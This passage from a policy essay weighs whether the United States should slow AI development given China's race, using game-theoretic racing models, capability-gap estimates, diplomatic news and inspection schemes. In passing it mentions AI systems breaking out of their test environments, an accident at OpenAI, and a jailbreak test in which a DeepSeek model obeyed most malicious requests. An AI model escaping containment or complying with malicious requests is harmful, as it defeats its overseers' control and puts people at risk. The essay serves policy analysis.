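The next table changes the rival's risk and keeps everything else the same.

| The rival | Total risk without restraint | Total risk with restraint | Restraint pays if home's chance of arriving first stays above |
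| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a 20% risk | 12% | 11% | 53% |
| Runs a 10% risk, the same as home before its rules | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Runs a 40% risk | 16% | 19% | 69% |
| Cuts its risk from 20% to 15% when home shows restraint | 12% | 9% | 30% |

If the rival country is no more reckless than the home country was before it adopted its rules, restraint lowers the risk however far the home country falls behind. The argument against restraint therefore depends on the rival being less careful, unless the rival's victory would be bad for some other reason.

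Many Americans think a Chinese victory would be bad even without a catastrophe, because a Chinese government in full control of superintelligence might use it to dominate other countries. In the original example, the rival wins without a catastrophe 16% of the time if the home country does not hold back and 32% if it does. Those extra 16 points cancel the one-point fall in catastrophic risk if people consider such a victory one sixteenth as bad as a catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about restraint because one of them fears Chinese power more.

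### Why a close race is dangerous

In the last row of the table, the rival can respond to what home does. The best-known model of such responses is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes.

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a safe victory by another team is as bad as a disaster.

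Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

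*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's system has an 80% chance of causing disaster. If the enmity is 0.4, the chance is 50%, and at 0.2 it is zero.

In another version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters more to the outcome than cutting corners does.

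| Maximum capability | What the teams know | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **μ = 1** | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **μ = 1** | Both capabilities | 23% | 42% | 67% |
| **μ = 4** | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **μ = 4** | Both capabilities | 6% | 12% | 23% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk most when skill matters little. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how close they are to each other. Teams that know they are almost level also know that a small cut in safety would decide the race, while the same cut only slightly improves the expected chances of a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand.

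The formula supports part of the American position, since a leader can maintain a higher level of safety if it is further ahead. But the leader gets this benefit only if it gives up some of its lead to improve safety, which a government that refuses ever to slow down will not do. How a country keeps its lead also matters. If export controls on chips doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the level of safety the leader could maintain would not change.

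The model is highly simplified. Teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and suffer equally from a disaster. Safety work in the model always slows teams down, but a real company whose AI systems keep breaking out of their test environments may lose more time than a more careful one.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Liu and Widder (2026) recall the episode in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* to ask how real the race is.

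Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on what is measured. Stanford University's AI Index compared scores on a website where users choose between two models' answers, and found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in the year to February 2025. But ordinary users' preferences are weak evidence of how models perform on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combined many benchmarks and estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

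A long pause could erase a seven-month American lead, but a short delay would leave most of it intact. If the United States worked at half speed for a year while China continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by six months, to one. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If having less to copy slowed them to 70% of their usual speed, the lead would shrink by only about two and a half months. A four-week safety test before each release would hardly affect the lead, particularly if researchers could work on the next model during the test.

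The gap in chips is wider. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, and that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. The US Commerce Department had just restricted access further, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Good software can make up for some of the missing chips, but an official who thinks China is years behind in hardware will find it harder to argue that a brief delay would let China overtake the United States.

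Chinese companies may also be aiming at something other than superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a shortage of resources and the government's priorities have led them to compete in other ways. For instance, the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for superintelligence.

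Americans have overestimated a rival before. After Sputnik, some intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the resulting "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had begun to photograph Soviet territory, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union, which may have had as few as four launchers.

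Much of the error came from estimating what Soviet factories could produce and assuming that the government would produce it. People who infer from China's engineers and power stations that China is racing to build superintelligence may be making the same mistake. The comparison is limited because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, whereas no American could inspect a Soviet missile in 1959. The greatest uncertainty in AI is about American and Chinese companies' unreleased models and the two governments' intentions.

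### Is China less careful?

China regulates some AI products more strictly than the United States does. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. This is closer to licensing than anything in American federal law or in SB 1047, the California bill whose opponents warned that it would help China.

However, the Chinese authorities largely look for politically unwelcome content, and the rules exempt systems that companies use only internally. A model could comply with every restriction on political topics such as Tiananmen Square and still help someone make a weapon.

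Chinese institutions have also begun to address the more extreme dangers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks.

So far, tests of models favour the American companies. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers work for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so others can repeat the test. The Future of Life Institute, which has no such motive, graded seven companies' safety practices in July 2025 and gave both Chinese companies a failing grade and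 the best American company a C+.

These results concern misuse and published policies, not the separate danger of an accident with a more advanced system. The worst known accident of that kind happened at OpenAI, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies disclose more than Chinese companies, so a lack of reports from China is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong there. Still, the evidence that China's developers have weaker safeguards against criminals is much better than the evidence that they are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

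### Racing can provoke the rival

The assumption that China will press on whatever the United States does is hard to check, because nobody has offered China a serious agreement to slow down. The two governments' statements in 2026 do not fit the assumption very well. When Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Xi's remarks are limited evidence of what China would do, because such statements are easy to make and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader.

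Chinese commentators doubt American motives. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think Amodei and his opponents both want to contain China. The charge serves Chinese propaganda, but it has some basis. Amodei wants to slow AI without losing the American lead, and he has named controls on chip exports as one way to do it.

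Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence that China was racing to superintelligence was thin, and that American talk of such a race could start one. The missile gap had a somewhat similar result. The United States built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, which left the Soviet Union far behind, and in 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to make up the difference.

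In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They reply that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes the other country more likely to race.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is instead a trust dilemma. They point out that the usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival about to lose might attack first, a hurried developer might lose control of the system, and the winning government might use its new power against its own citizens. Each country would then be better off if neither raced, and would race only for fear that the other will.

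The table ranks the outcomes for one country from 4, the best, to 1, the worst.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Trust dilemma** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country wants to cheat even if it is certain that the other will keep its word, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, an agreement can work without penalties if each country has good evidence that the other is holding back.

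Whether two countries have a selfish reason to race for superintelligence depends largely on how dangerous they think winning is. Suppose a country values sole control of a safe superintelligence at 100, a world in which nobody has one at 60, and catastrophe at 0. It prefers racing alone to mutual restraint only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 40%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But Trump has said that people who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen", and a leader who believes that has no selfish reason to give up the race.

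A race with more than two participants is harder to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers each judge whether a system is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous system safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them released it. Very few of the 72 programmes could afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement between the United States and China is worth more than one might expect from the number of programmes.

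### Talks and declarations

The United States and China had already reached one agreement about AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. The meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September led to a commitment to communicate better about AI's risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In Washington they set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to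 keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI.

The dialogue and incident channel agreed between the United States and China do not slow AI development in either country. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Garekar, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), thinks serious cooperation is unlikely until a major incident occurs. An incident channel could still help, because a government that cannot tell an accident from an attack may retaliate against the wrong country.

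Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

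On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue the plan, which Burnham's office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), as president of the G20 in 2027. No country has yet bound itself to either proposal.

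Governments did reach a narrower agreement in Geneva on 21 November, when they decided, after 13 years of discussion, to start writing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that nobody has settled whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

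### Restraint that depends on the rival

The rival-state argument is strongest against a country that slows down alone and stays slow whatever others do. Few advocates of restraint propose slowing down alone for long. Amodei, for example, proposes three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

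Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, which reduces its lead only slightly. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that Amodei would consider a temporary halt only if other major countries joined, and that he doubts such an agreement would last. He hopes that less drastic measures, including national rules and limits on chip exports and distillation, will gain one or two more years for safety research.

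Any agreement has to deal with cheating, which Bostrom saw as one of the dangers of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it in 1972. By contrast, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union abolishing their medium-range land-based missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it.

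AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Developers use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models how this delay affects an agreement between two firms. A firm that breaks the agreement keeps its progress hidden until it deploys the result. The longer that takes, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. If the rival takes six months to notice instead of one, the race may already be over.

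Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model have no agreement to protect. Under an agreement, each side needs to know whether the other is complying, and ideally little else. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was not training a new model, without learning how good the existing models were, both sides could check compliance without gaining the kind of information that encourages them to race.

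Data centres are the obvious place to inspect, because they are large, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips that few companies can make. Inspections will become less reliable as algorithms improve, because work on a frontier model will need fewer chips and be easier to hide. Evaluators inside the companies would notice more, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving the other's experts that access. The two governments might accept inspectors from a third country.

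A government that is unsure whether its rival would slow down can make its own restraint conditional. The United States could offer to limit the pace of its largest training runs from a certain date, provided that China did the same and admitted inspectors, and reserve the right to resume if the inspectors found a violation. If China refused, the United States would have lost almost no time and would have better evidence that China intends to continue. If China accepted and then cheated, the loss would depend on how long the cheating went unnoticed. For example, if the United States started seven months ahead and worked at half speed while China worked at full speed, it would still be at least five months ahead if inspectors discovered the violation within four months.
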